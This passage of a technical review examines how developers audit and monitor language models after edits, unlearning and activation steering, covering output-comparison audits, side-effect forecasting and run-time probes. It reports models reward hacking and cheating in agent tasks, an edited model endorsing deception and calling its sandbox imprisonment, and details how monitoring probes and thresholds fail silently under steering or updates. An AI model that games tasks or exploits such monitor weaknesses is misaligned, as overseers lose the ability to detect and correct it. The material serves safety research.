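To test whether the audit finds real changes, Pope and colleagues introduced some deliberately. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a narcissist, a Hindu or a supporter of gun rights, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They tested each of 36 personas four times, using only prompts written for the other 35. In one example, the prompt stated that same-sex attraction is natural. The ordinary model cited current science, while the instructed one cited the Vedas and Puranas, and GPT-5 correctly described the instructed model's point of view as Hindu.

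At least one accepted description matched the planted persona in every test, and on average 65% of the groups produced a match. The rate varied widely between personas. It was 88% for a wish to influence the world but 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model was reluctant to adopt that persona. The rates for support for gun rights and opposition to abortion were both below 50%. The model did adopt these two views when asked, but it expressed them only when a prompt raised a related topic.

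The perfect recovery rate partly reflects a lenient test and easy targets. A single match among 35 groups counted as success, and another language model decided what was a match. That model agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, so a few of the matches for the weakest personas could be errors. The planted changes were also very easy to detect, with an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 in the real cases below. The experiment shows that the procedure works on large, pervasive changes, but it gives little indication of how many subtle ones the procedure would miss.

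### Ten edited facts and a drift towards Albania

Pope and colleagues then audited three real changes to open models. The first was further training of Llama-3.1-8B on the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The second was a set of ten ROME edits to Llama3-8B, and the third was training by other researchers to make Llama2-7B forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of accepted descriptions over three runs.

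| Change | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) | Average AUC of accepted descriptions | Judgments per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 | 0.70–0.74 | 120 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37 | 13 | 0.63–0.71 | 200 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | Fewer than 1 | 0.58–0.59 | 400 |

Training on reasoning changes a model throughout, so the long list in the top row is expected. The ROME result is more interesting because editing ten facts should affect very little. One edit made the model say that Abel Seyler lived in Tirana, Albania, when he died, and another made it say that Mohammad Naseem lived in Tajikistan when he died. The other eight changed dates, parents and universities.

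By the usual checks, the edits had gone fairly well. Accuracy on the edited questions rose from 36% to 98%, and rewording the questions made no difference. Accuracy on questions that depended on an edited fact hardly improved, from 57% to 59%, so the ripple effect was again missing. Facts about similar subjects scored 80% for stability, which suggests some spillover. The usual persona score, based on the probability that the next token is "Yes" or "No", changed by an average of only about 1.5 percentage points across 135 traits.

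The written answers had changed far more. When asked to complete sentences about film and television actors, the original model listed their roles and career dates, with some errors. The edited model often turned the actors into exiles, prisoners or victims of assassination, with links to the USSR or Albania. Using this description, the judge distinguished the two models with an AUC of 0.88 within the group. Belarus, Albania and the USSR also appeared in answers about sport, music and common misconceptions. The edited model also tended to turn open questions into questionnaires with rating scales and diagnostic labels.

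Pope and colleagues attribute the political drift to spillover from the edited facts, and suggest that the questionnaires come from the structured format of the questions used for editing. Spillover is a plausible explanation for the Albanian part of the drift, because the edits mention Tirana, but no edit mentions Belarus. The study also tested only one set of ten edits, applied one after another to the same model. Repeating the audit with ten facts about Brazil, for example, would show whether the drift follows the content of the edits or whether accumulated damage pushes this model towards Eastern European politics whatever the edits are about.

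The audit also found some ethical drift. The edited model was more willing to endorse maximising its impact at any cost, to treat deception as a tool, and to describe a sandbox (an isolated environment for testing software) as imprisonment. This evidence is much weaker: the published examples have AUCs of only about 0.58 to 0.61, and on other groups of prompts the sandbox description scored 0.49, no better than chance. Some of the descriptions also mix ethics with other differences. One contrasts scripture-backed doubts about seeking followers with self-help marketing that sometimes favours global influence, and a judge could tell those apart without considering ethics. I would treat the drift towards Albania as established for this model, and the ethical drift as a good reason to run a more specific test.

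### A nearly clean result

The Harry Potter case matters because an audit that always finds something is useless. No description passed on Persona in any of the three runs, and almost none passed on TruthfulQA, even though this case had the most judgments per description and so the best chance of detecting a small change. Unlearning the novels seems not to have changed the model's expressed values.

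About ten descriptions passed on BOLD. The model made to forget Harry Potter was more likely to leave a sentence unfinished, fill it with generic text or get a fact wrong, on subjects such as religious denominations and careers in psychology. None of the descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. A developer who had tested the model only on values and misconceptions would have missed the problem.

The effect was mild, with a highest AUC of 0.64, and it depended on the judge. When Pope and colleagues repeated the audit with two other judges, the total over all three banks fell from about ten descriptions to one with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two with GPT-5-nano. For the ROME edits, it fell from about 88 to 42 and 50, respectively. All three judges ranked the interventions in the same order, from training on reasoning down to unlearning, so the number of accepted descriptions is more useful for comparing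 interventions under one judge than for counting side effects.

### Single letters and written answers

The yes-or-no scores missed the effects of the ROME edits because they measure only one token. Two models can both begin with "No" and then write very different paragraphs. Similarly, the model trained on reasoning changed its agreement with narcissistic statements by only 4 points, but it replaced blunt answers with step-by-step analysis of what the statements meant, and the judge could tell the models apart with an AUC of 0.90.

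None of these three cases involved a steering vector, but steering has the same problem. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported in *Ghost Hunt* that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. They tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, by steering 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. No single steering intervention worked across a whole family of models without breaking them. A developer searching for one needs to know when a model has broken, and a multiple-choice benchmark may not reveal it. A disturbance too small to change a one-letter answer can still spoil a written one, because a written answer has many tokens where an error could occur.

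Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate a change. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had been trained to unlearn hacking knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the figures. Some of the models scored close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, when they had to pick one of four letters, so a developer who relied on that test would have reported a successful removal. But when the researchers removed the letters and compared the probability that each model gave to the text of each answer, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known before unlearning.

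This is still a comparison of outputs, since the model outputs the answer probabilities too. The letters were a poor test, and a better one on the same questions exposed the problem. Developers who compare outputs should therefore include free text, and token probabilities where they have them.

### Prompt banks, rare failures and live use

Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on the prompt bank. In the Harry Potter case, almost no unintended effects appeared with two of the three banks. Broad changes, such as a more analytical tone, show up with nearly any prompts. Detecting narrow changes requires prompts on the right subject, which the developer may not know.

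In the persona experiment, prompts about wanting a large following brought out 95% of the other planted personas, and prompts about life having no meaning brought out 94%, while prompts about conservative politics brought out only 41%. Some of the best prompts concerned views that the model itself would be unlikely to adopt, such as opposition to LGBTQ rights, which brought out 87%. A developer with a small budget could start with the subjects that produce the most varied answers and add prompts close to whatever the intervention targeted.

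Rare failures are harder to find, because the audit looks at typical answers. If a side effect alters one answer in a hundred within a group, the 20 answers that GPT-5 reads from the changed model have only about an 18% chance of including an altered one. Even if GPT-5 described the side effect perfectly, and the judge recognised every altered answer and scored the others at random, the AUC would be 0.505, far too low to pass. The prompt banks also contain no jailbreaks, so the audit would not have found the weakened refusals that Xiong and colleagues measured under attack. Deliberately hidden behaviour is even harder to find. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) tested a range of techniques and found that some could flag a tampered model but none reliably revealed the hidden behaviour. A later section covers the further difficulty of dormant changes and models that recognise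 a test.

Pope and colleagues recommend the method for audits after a change, not for real-time monitoring, because the cost grows with the number of descriptions and tests. A developer could afford to repeat an audit before every release. Each description cost about $0.09 on average, so the 200 descriptions for one intervention came to roughly $15 to $20. Most of the money went on GPT-5, which costs far more per token than the judge, although the judge processed most of the text. These figures exclude the computing needed to generate the answers, which numbered between 16,000 and 82,000 for each intervention and prompt bank.

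Comparing outputs on live traffic would be difficult even if the judgments cost nothing, because the developer would still have to run the reference model on every request. Each verdict also combines a hundred or more judgments, so it can show that a model has started to drift towards Albania, but not whether to withhold a particular reply from a customer.

To reduce the dependence on prompts, Pope and colleagues propose replacing the fixed bank with a search that samples more heavily where the two models' answers begin to diverge. They also propose showing the judge short conversations, since some differences may appear only after several turns, and applying the same statistical test to the summary themes as to the individual descriptions. The description of a problem found in an audit can then guide its repair. To counter the edited model's political tangents, they suggest training it to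 stay on the subject, with separate training to counter its ethical drift. For the model that had forgotten Harry Potter, they suggest training on examples of complete, detailed and factually grounded answers.

An adaptive search could find narrower side effects than a fixed prompt bank of the same size. But it needs an initial divergence to guide it, so it can't adapt toward a side effect that appears on none of the opening prompts.

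## The case for forecasting side effects before steering

A developer who doesn't know which prompts to try could predict which behaviours a steering vector is likely to disturb, and test those first. Researchers who favour forecasting argue that side effects follow regular patterns, and that a developer can work out much of the pattern from the unmodified model. The main evidence comes from *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, in which Ong, Sim and colleagues at Singapore Management University measured how steering one behaviour changes 66 others, then tried to predict the results without steering.

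### Measuring every pair of behaviours

The 67 behaviours come from seven areas, including coding, tutoring, customer support and safety. They include thoroughness, empathy, disclosing uncertainty and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, the researchers built an average-difference vector from about 50 pairs of prompts in three open models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some vectors did not reliably change the behaviour they were built for, which left 52 usable vectors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The behaviours without usable vectors stayed in the study as possible side effects.

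The researchers used 96 prompts from six settings so that many kinds of side effect could appear. One prompt is just "Book me a flight". Another comes from a customer whose app has crashed for the third time, and another from a user who asks how a certain password attack works, for an authorised security test.

For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths, negative and positive, over which the model still wrote coherent text. They then generated four replies to every prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range, about 128,000 replies per model. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

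The results fill a table called the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour i and a column for each measured behaviour j. To compute one entry, the researchers take one prompt at a time and fit a straight line to the scores for j against the strength α used to steer i. The slope of that line is

β = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where s is the score of a reply, ᾱ is the average strength, and the sums run over the prompt's 20 replies. The entry M_ij is the average of the 96 slopes.

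Suppose the researchers steer thoroughness at strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the average scores for disclosing uncertainty on one prompt are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.5. The slope of the fitted line is 0.012/0.001, or 12 points per unit of strength. The range of strengths is 0.04 wide, so the line rises 12 × 0.04 = 0.48 points from one end to the other. Ong and colleagues report side effects as changes over the whole range because the ranges differ between vectors.

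To separate side effects from chance, they compare each entry with the variation between prompts:

t = M_ij / (σ/√96)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the slopes. If the average slope is 12 and σ is 40, t is about 2.9, and chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about four times in a thousand. Each model has more than 3,000 pairs to test, so the researchers apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, as Pope and colleagues do, and treat entries that fail it as zero.

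### Many side effects and one dominant pattern

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs passed, depending on the model, so steering one behaviour shifted 22 to 33 others on average. The median shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points, about twice the smallest shift the study could detect. The largest shift in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering the model to explain its policies more clearly made it offer far more unrequested help.

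Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. This result does not contradict Korznikov and colleagues' finding that random directions raise harmful compliance, because the control was small and none of the six settings consists of plainly harmful requests.

A single pattern, in which each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix. The pattern contrasts elaboration with terseness. A vector that makes the model volunteer suggestions usually also adds examples and background explanation and makes minimal answers rarer, while other vectors do the reverse.

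The pattern remained when the researchers corrected the scores for reply length. The correction was needed because the judge might give longer replies higher scores on many behaviours, which would create such a pattern artificially. In scores from unsteered replies, the strongest shared pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so most of the regularity came from steering.

A few measures, such as how often the model gives examples, would therefore pick up much of the disturbance. They would be less reliable for detecting changes in safety behaviour. In both Gemma models, more than half of the significant change in the four core safety behaviours (in squared terms) lay outside the dominant pattern, although in Qwen most of it lay inside. A developer who tracked only how elaborate the replies were could miss a change in refusals.

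### Why similar vectors need not have similar effects

An obvious way to forecast a side effect is to compare the steering vector for the behaviour being steered with the vector for the behaviour that might change. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the vectors for thoroughness and for disclosing uncertainty are similar, steering towards one behaviour should presumably increase the other.

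In Gemma-3-4B this works in only one direction. Steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. With invented numbers, the matrix for these two behaviours might look like this:

| Steered behaviour | Change in thoroughness | Change in uncertainty disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncertainty disclosure | −0.2 | +0.6 |

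Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so a rule that uses only similarity must predict the same number for the +0.3 and the −0.2. The best compromise is their average, +0.05, which is off by 0.25 in both cases and has the wrong sign in one. A more sophisticated measure has the same problem if it is symmetric, meaning that f(a, b) = f(b, a).

Such pairs are fairly common. Among the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). These are unlikely to be due to chance, because when the researchers identified opposite-signed pairs using half the prompts, 92% to 99% kept those signs in the other half.

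Ong and colleagues tested how well similarity predicts side effects by leaving out one behaviour at a time and predicting its side effects from a straight line fitted to the rest. Plain cosine similarity explained 19% of the variance in Qwen, 6% in Gemma-3-4B and 1% in Gemma-3-12B. The best refinement reached 23%, but different versions worked best in different models, so a developer would need the measured matrix to know which to use. Most pairs agree in sign, so opposite signs can't be the only reason for these low figures, and similarity also predicts the size of an effect poorly.

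### The refusal direction as a safety check

Developers might use the same shortcut for safety, by computing a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and treating a low value as reassuring. This check works only if vectors that point along the refusal direction increase refusal and vectors that point against it reduce refusal. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship, so low similarity to the refusal direction is not evidence that a vector is safe. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and the 95% confidence intervals extended no higher than +0.19.

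Two differences between the studies may explain why this result seems inconsistent with the strong correlation that Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in most of their models. They measured the success of jailbreaks, whereas Ong and colleagues measured how strictly models refused prompts without jailbreaks. Li, Fastowski and colleagues also used only a few vectors, which fell into two groups, one along the refusal direction and one against it. A strong correlation is easier to get from two well-separated groups than from about 50 varied vectors.

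Their own results also count against using low similarity as a safety check. Removing the refusal part of each vector made the similarity exactly zero, but in the five larger models the effect on jailbreaks shrank by only about 11% to 25%. In Qwen 14B, for example, the average change in one jailbreak's success fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

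### Forecasting with a propagation map and probes

Ong and colleagues' forecast avoids the symmetry problem by using a steering vector for the steered behaviour and a probe for the behaviour that might change as a result. The direction that best produces a behaviour may not be the one that best reveals it, so the forecast can differ depending on which behaviour the developer steers.

The method needs only ordinary text. The researchers collected 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model and recorded the activations at two layers: the one where they would add a steering vector, and another four or five layers later. They then fitted two things to these recordings:

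- a linear probe r_j for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the later activation;
- a propagation map W, a matrix that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.

The forecast for steering i and measuring j is

M̂_ij = (Wv_i)·r_j

The map estimates what the steering vector will become a few layers later, and the probe estimates how that change will affect the behaviour.

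A toy example in two dimensions shows how this can produce opposite signs. Let the vector for thoroughness be (1, 0) and the vector for disclosing uncertainty be (0, 1). Suppose the map turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. Let the probe for thoroughness be (2, −1) and the probe for disclosing uncertainty be (−1, 2). Then:

- steering towards thoroughness gives (1, 1)·(−1, 2) = 1, so the model should disclose more uncertainty;
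- steering towards disclosing uncertainty gives (0, 1)·(2, −1) = −1, so the model should become less thorough.

The two steering vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, which predicts neither effect. Without the map, the forecast for steering towards thoroughness would be (1, 0)·(−1, 2) = −1, which has the wrong sign.

To test the forecast, the researchers predicted the side effects of steering each behaviour without using that behaviour's measured results. They counted only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could reliably detect in ordinary text. The forecast predicted the correct direction for 68% to 78% of the side effects it ranked in the largest tenth, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

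The forecast also takes much less computing time than measurement. Generating and scoring the replies for a full matrix takes roughly 200 hours on a single graphics processor, while the forecast needs only one or two percent as many replies.

### What the forecast misses

The appendices compare the forecast with a tougher baseline, plain cosine similarity. Tested in the same way, cosine similarity predicted the direction correctly 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, against 68%, 78% and 71% for the forecast. In a matched comparison, none of the three differences was statistically significant. A symmetric measure can do this well because, for most pairs of behaviours, the side effect has the same sign whichever one is steered.

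The forecast has a clearer advantage over cosine similarity in ranking side effects. Ong and colleagues calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured orders, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For newly steered behaviours, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.39 with the forecast and 0.14 to 0.28 with cosine similarity. Noise in the measurements would limit even a perfect forecast to between 0.83 and 0.91. The forecast also covers behaviours that have no usable steering vector, for which cosine similarity can't be computed.

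The forecast still misses most of the largest side effects. The tenth of effects it ranked highest included only 18% to 23% of the largest tenth measured, compared with 10% for a random pick. It predicted the direction of those correctly at least 90% of the time. A developer who checked the top half of the list would find 62% to 69% of the largest effects, compared with 50% by chance.

A simpler method is better than the forecast at finding large effects. Some behaviours move a lot whichever vector the developer adds, so the researchers ranked behaviours by how much they had moved on average under other vectors. Of the five behaviours this method flagged for each vector, 42% to 54% were among the most affected, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. But someone has to measure the matrix first. A developer who steers the same model repeatedly could do that once, keep a list of sensitive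 behaviours, and use the forecast to estimate which way each will move.

The propagation map can also help a developer decide which vectors to test most thoroughly. The length of Wv, which the developer can compute before steering, correlated with the vectors' total side effects at 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Part of this correlation arose because the researchers had calibrated the steering to be gentler for more disruptive vectors. After they adjusted for this, the correlations were 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the lowest, for Gemma-3-4B, could be due to chance.

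Most of the forecast's error comes from the probes. When the researchers steered the models and gave the probes the real change in activations, the ranking correlation was still only 0.33 to 0.45. Refitting the probes to data from steered models raised it to 0.65 to 0.70. The activations evidently contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract, which is a concern for run-time monitors that rely on such probes.

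The forecast also predicts changes in safety behaviours poorly. For the four core safety behaviours, the ranking correlations were 0.18 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 in Qwen. For a broader set of ten, they were 0.11 and 0.07, lower than with the simpler method based on average movement.

All of these figures depend on the judge. A second model agreed closely with it, but the human check was limited. One researcher corrected ratings drafted by a language model, and the corrected ratings agreed well enough with the judge's on only four of 15 behaviours. The four included empathy and detecting harmful intent.

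The matrix also averages over six settings, and effects specific to one setting were hard to reproduce. After the researchers subtracted each pair's overall average, the remainders in the two halves of the data correlated at only 0.28. So the method is poorly suited to side effects that appear only on one kind of request. Like a fixed test suite, it also can't flag behaviours missing from its list.

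### How far straight-line reasoning reaches

The forecast's formula implies that side effects add up and scale. If α multiplies the steering vector, it multiplies the forecast too:

(W(αv))·r = α(Wv·r)

The forecast for two vectors added together is likewise the sum of their separate forecasts:

(W(v₁ + v₂))·r = Wv₁·r + Wv₂·r

Hewitt's vector breaks the rule for scaling because it switches between four tasks as its strength changes. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. Suppose the forecast correctly predicts more negative sentiment at the strength that produces it. At the other three strengths, it would still predict a larger or smaller change in sentiment, even though the vector steers the model towards other tasks.

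The rule for sums fails for his pair of vectors that together steer for an unrelated third task. If the forecast for each vector alone is zero on the third task, the forecast for their sum is also zero, so it would miss the main effect of combining them.

Hewitt sees no reason to think that average-difference vectors are more natural than these trained vectors, though a critic could object that he trained them to behave strangely. He argues that trained vectors steer and preserve quality better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely. That is a fair challenge, and it matters for developers who train their vectors. But he also accepts that some directions may really be linear.

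Ong and colleagues got more orderly results in large part because they calibrated their steering strengths. They used the strongest steering that didn't make the text repetitive or raise its perplexity by more than 20%. In the Gemma models, the added vector was at most a tenth as long as a typical activation. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so a model can respond nearly linearly to weak steering even if its response to strong steering is unpredictable.

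The researchers tested whether a straight line fit the side effects they had found significant. It failed to fit in 12%, 20% and 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A curve typically explained only another 6% to 8% of the variance. The fit was worst in Qwen, where the added vectors were also far longer relative to the model's activations, at 30% to 80% of the activations' typical length.

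However, their check can miss a side effect that appears at both ends of the range. Suppose accuracy is 4 without steering and drops to 3 at each end. The best-fitting straight line is flat, so the matrix shows no side effect, and the check for curvature skips that entry because its slope isn't significant. When Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet, exam accuracy followed this pattern, falling when the strength went far enough in either direction. A developer who uses the matrix should therefore also compare the steered model's scores at each end of the range with the unsteered score.

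The effect of a steering vector can also be sharply nonlinear in its strength even when nobody designed the vector as a counterexample. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports tests of five traits in a 35-billion-parameter model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with steering strength and then collapsed abruptly. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse, while high strengths produced a new, stable behaviour. Neither the vector's length nor the probe's accuracy predicted which pattern would occur.

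*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) also finds that the response isn't proportional to steering strength, so a fitted slope depends on the range of strengths tested. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds few theoretical accounts of how the effects change with strength, so researchers can't yet rely on theory instead.

The forecast is therefore most useful to a developer who plans to add one average-difference vector at a strength within a calibrated range and wants to know which behaviours to test first. The developer would need new measurements to raise the strength beyond that range. Adding a second vector would also require new measurements, because Ong and colleagues steered with only one at a time.

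## The case for reading activations while the model runs

Forecasts and audits both end before customers send any requests. Researchers who favour run-time monitoring argue that if a side effect appears only on certain requests, the developer has to catch it on those requests. They prefer monitoring activations to monitoring replies because activations can contain information that does not appear in the reply.

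Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards reading activations while the model runs. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that developers have mostly monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, and that this may catch fewer problems as models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey is concerned with misaligned behaviour in general, not steering, but the argument also applies to steering because a steering vector changes the activations before it changes any text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

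### Probes on live requests

The cheapest run-time monitor is a probe. For each token it computes

s = w·h + b

and raises an alarm when s reaches a threshold T. The developer fits the direction w to labelled examples, and b is a constant that only moves the zero point. In Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 numbers, so one probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, while the model needs roughly 8 billion. A developer could run a thousand probes on every token and add less than a tenth of a percent to the arithmetic.

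Reading activations takes little compute, which matters at the scale of live traffic. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, points out that a recent Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts, far too many for people to read and very expensive for a second language model to judge. Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task through a shortcut, such as copying a remembered solution, instead of doing what was asked. It found the direction for the probes by taking the average difference between activations on simple synthetic code examples. The probes caught cases that a language model missed when it read the written reasoning, and they worked on tasks well beyond the examples used to build them.

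Reward hacking was an unusually common behavior to monitor for. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the benchmark and on which of three leading open models it tested. A side effect might be much rarer, and then a larger share of a probe's alarms would be false. For example, if a probe catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, about 95% of its alarms are correct when half the attempts are bad, but fewer than 2% are correct when one in a thousand is bad.

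Some probes give a warning before the reply starts. In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built average-difference vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They projected the activation at the last token of the prompt onto each vector, and found that the projection correlated with how strongly the reply showed the trait, at 0.75 to 0.83 in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But much of this correlation came from the difference between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it. The correlation was weaker among prompts of the same kind, where a monitor would have to catch most side effects, because users rarely ask a deployed model to show these traits.

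### The same score in different situations

A high score may also mean different things on different requests. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tested a reward-hacking score on language models acting as agents in a text-based household game. They added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished. At each step, they tried to predict from the score whether the agent's next action would be bad.

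Wilhelm and Kao measured success by average precision, which for a random ranking equals the share of steps that are bad, here about 53%. The activation score alone raised average precision by only 0.020. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation, such as the previous action and whether a cheat was available, increased the gain to 0.164. The variant with the highest average activation score did not cheat the most. They conclude that the score measures a tendency, which becomes an action only when the situation allows it.

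The plain probe did better on explicit cheating. Only 184 steps, or about 2.5%, led to a cheat, and the activation score alone separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.77, slightly better than the version with context. Context evidently matters more when the target is a loose category like "bad action" than when it is the behaviour the probe was built for. The fifth of steps with the highest scores included 68% of the cheats, but only about one in twelve steps in that fifth led to a cheat. A developer could therefore use the score to choose steps for a closer check, but not to block actions outright.

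A probe can also learn the wrong feature. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that early probes for truthfulness failed even on negated statements, which suggests that they had learned other features that correlated with truth in the training data.

### How steering moves the score

The main objection to probes on a steered model is the one from the toy case: adding a vector moves the score whatever the model goes on to write. If a developer adds αv at the layer where the probe reads, the score becomes

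w·(h + αv) + b = s + α(w·v)

With α = 8 and w·v = 0.25, every score rises by 2.

How much harm this does depends on how far apart the scores of harmless and harmful requests were. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 4, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the developer has set T at 2.33 so that the probe flags 1% of harmless requests.

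| Steering | Shift in every score | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |
| α = 8, w·v = 0.25 | +2 | 37% | Over 99.9% | 0.998 |
| α = 8, w·v = −0.25 | −2 | Almost none | 37% | 0.998 |

In the bottom row, the probe misses most harmful requests and produces almost no false alarms, so the developer might take the low number of alarms as a good sign. The AUROC is the same in every row because it depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order.

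The shift is largest when the same direction is used for both steering and probing. This is a natural choice for a developer who has a persona vector, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) does this to compare the two uses. The paper also makes the push proportional to the length of h, so the shift varies from token to token and no single correction is exact for every token.

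A large shift in activations need not come with any change in behaviour. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of persona drift in long coding sessions, includes a test that steered Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis, a direction that Lu and colleagues (2026) associate with a model's trained assistant persona. As the steering strength increased, the projection onto the axis moved smoothly back to its usual assistant range, but the judged behaviour did not recover. Behaviour scores tended to fall as the projection rose (correlation −0.80). Someone monitoring only the projection would have wrongly concluded that the steering had worked.

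Subtracting α(w·v) corrects the threshold at the steered layer, but the corrected score can reflect the steering only through words the steered model has already written. Suppose the developer adds the vector after layer 13. On any given text, the steered model and the reference model compute the same h up to that point, so the corrected score equals the reference model's score. If the vector weakens refusal, it does so by changing what layers 14 and above compute, which a probe at layer 13 cannot measure.

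Deleting a direction is worse for a probe than adding one. In the toy case, the probe w = v separated the warm prompts from the cold ones before the deletion. Afterward, all four prompts score 0, so no threshold can separate them.

### Recalibrating the probe

Reading a later layer lets the probe detect the model's reaction to the vector, but the developer has to measure the shift there because it is no longer a known constant. The best measurements of how thresholds fail come from model updates, not from steering. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports tests in which thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and each model was then replaced with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 main comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest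 rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

A check based on AUROC therefore flagged only 2% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, across all the layers Shire and Kim examined. They got much better results by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and estimating the false-alarm rate from the average and spread of the scores. This method caught 92% of the damaged cases in the first phase of the study and correctly cleared 90% of the others.

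To repair the threshold, the developer scores the stored harmless prompts again and moves T to the value that 1% of them exceed. In the nine comparisons of the first phase, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without any new labels. The same procedure should work for a steering vector if the developer runs the stored prompts with the vector switched on. With conditional steering, the developer would need one threshold for requests that trigger the switch and another for those that don't.

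The stored reference prompts must not include harmful ones. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a reference set with high-scoring harmful prompts, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. If the threshold is set so that only the top 1% of reference scores exceed it, and harmful prompts make up that 1%, the threshold rises to the level of their scores.

After weight edits or unlearning, probes may need to be retrained, not just given a new threshold, because further training can change the direction in which a model represents a property. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes built on two open models and then changed the models. Compressing the weights to lower precision rarely harmed the probes' performance. After light fine-tuning, AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information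 were the most fragile. Across all updates, their AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that detect whether a request warrants refusal. New probes trained on the altered models recovered most of the loss, so the models usually still represented the information, but in a different direction.

Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through both versions of the model, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where a repair meant recovering at least half the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70. But Shire and Kim tested two such maps, and with one of them the false-alarm rate at the old threshold was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case, so a developer who uses such a map should also reset the probe's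 threshold.

The most direct evidence that recalibration helps with steering itself comes from Ong and colleagues, who found that probes refitted to text from steered models ranked side effects far better than probes fitted to ordinary text. Refitting needs labelled replies from the steered model, and probably new ones whenever the steering strength changes.

Recalibration can't help if steering removes the difference the probe relies on. *SteeringFrames* (2026) reports that steering a vision-language model by changing an image, rather than by adding a vector, reduced the refusal direction's AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests from 0.99 to 0.55. The result comes from one model and an unusual form of steering, but a uniform shift could not have caused the drop, and no choice of threshold would reverse it. Very few other studies have measured a safety probe's accuracy on steered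 activations.

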